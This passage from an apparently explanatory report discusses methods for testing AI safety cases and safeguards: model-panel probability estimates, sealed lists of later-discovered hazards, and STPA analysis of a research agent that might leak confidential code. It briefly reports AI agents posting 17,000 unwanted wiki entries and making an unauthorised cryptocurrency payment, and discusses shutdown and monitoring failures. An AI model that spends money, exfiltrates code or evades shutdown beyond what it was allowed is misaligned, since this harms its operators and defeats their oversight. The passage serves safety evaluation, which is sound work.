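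They also tried using AI to estimate how likely each defeater was to hold. Fifty instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, took on 40 different expert roles. The estimates were 71% that cyber risks would outpace monitoring and 67% that developers would have reasons not to shut a system down. These estimates varied by only a few percentage points over ten runs, so the method is repeatable, but all fifty instances can share the same errors because they are the same model.

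### Hiding later hazards from the analysts

A more direct test of general safeguards would use real hazards that people discovered only later. The organisers choose a past date and give analysts only the information about a system that was available then. The analysts list the hazards they can find, choose safeguards and write a claim for each safeguard. Somebody else keeps a sealed list of hazards discovered after that date. Once the claims are final, the organisers open the list and work out how much harm each hazard would have done with the safeguards in place.

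Suppose the sealed list has 20 hazards, eight of which the analysts had identified. The safeguards would have kept nine of the other 12 within the stated limits, a success rate of 75% on unidentified hazards. With only 12 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. The three failures may be more informative than the percentage, because if all three are leaks, the company needs better protection against leaks.

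The organisers should also record whether each failure contradicts a claim or lies outside it. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show the difference. The agents' 17,000 wiki posts would not contradict the payment claim, which covers only payments, but the trial would have revealed that the claim's list of exclusions omits unwanted posts. The unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet is more serious for the claim, because a limit at the bank can't stop it and it would break the condition that the agent has only one way to spend money.

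Anyone who has read about those incidents is no longer a suitable analyst, and an AI model may have learned about them in training. Barrett and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they tested their panel's forecasts. They used a model whose training data ended in October 2023 and 100 forecasting questions posted after 1 December 2023. The panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than the predictions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. This result is encouraging for the method of hiding the answers, but it doesn't show that the panel could find an unlisted hazard.

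The sealed list is biased because it contains only hazards that someone eventually found. It will under-represent slow or inconspicuous harms and omit catastrophes that have never happened, so a good score is weak evidence about either kind of hazard.

The solvent and detergent treatment of blood products went through an unplanned version of this trial. It worked against hepatitis C and failed against hepatitis A. Nobody could have leaked the answer about hepatitis C, because nobody knew it. A company can get the same advantage by sealing its claims today and scoring them against the hazards discovered over the next year, though it has to wait that long for the result.

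### What more enumeration costs and finds

The company could instead spend the money on a better list of hazards. Mylius (2025) tried this in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The paper applies Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use in aviation, rail and defence, to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send confidential code outside.

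The analyst starts with the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them, then draws a diagram of which people and programs control which others. For each control action, such as shutting the agent down, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if someone fails to take the action, takes it wrongly, takes it at the wrong time or continues it for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these failures might happen.

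Mylius found causes that a purely technical review could easily miss. For example, staff might delay a shutdown because managers want the research finished, or a command to clear the agent's memory might fail without anyone checking that it worked. STPA is good at finding such problems because it also examines people and programs that are working as intended.

But the study took a list of 18 hazards as given and examined only one in detail, so it found new causes of a known hazard and did not test whether STPA finds new hazards. New causes are still valuable, since a known hazard can do harm in a way nobody listed. The study had no comparison group that spent the same time on ordinary brainstorming, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find similar causes.

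The best figures on the effort required come from a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If each engineer worked half-time, the pilot took five person-months, or about five weeks of work per incident. That is little work for a large company, but Google made the judgement in hindsight, and the pilot concerned the reliability of a service, not harm from AI.

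A company can judge whether more searching is worthwhile by having two teams make separate lists of hazards. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are missing. The estimate depends on the teams searching independently. If they share blind spots, as the student programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the true number missing will be higher, and the estimate will be worst for hazards that neither team would think of.

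The same method can also improve the general safeguards, with much less work than studying everything the agent does. The payment claim relies on three control actions: the bank refuses a payment, the bank blocks the account, and the finance staff reopen it. Applying STPA's four questions to each action gives 12 questions, which two people could work through in an afternoon. They might find that the staff would reopen the account before a supplier had replied, or that a block on a Friday evening would leave an urgent bill unpaid until Monday.
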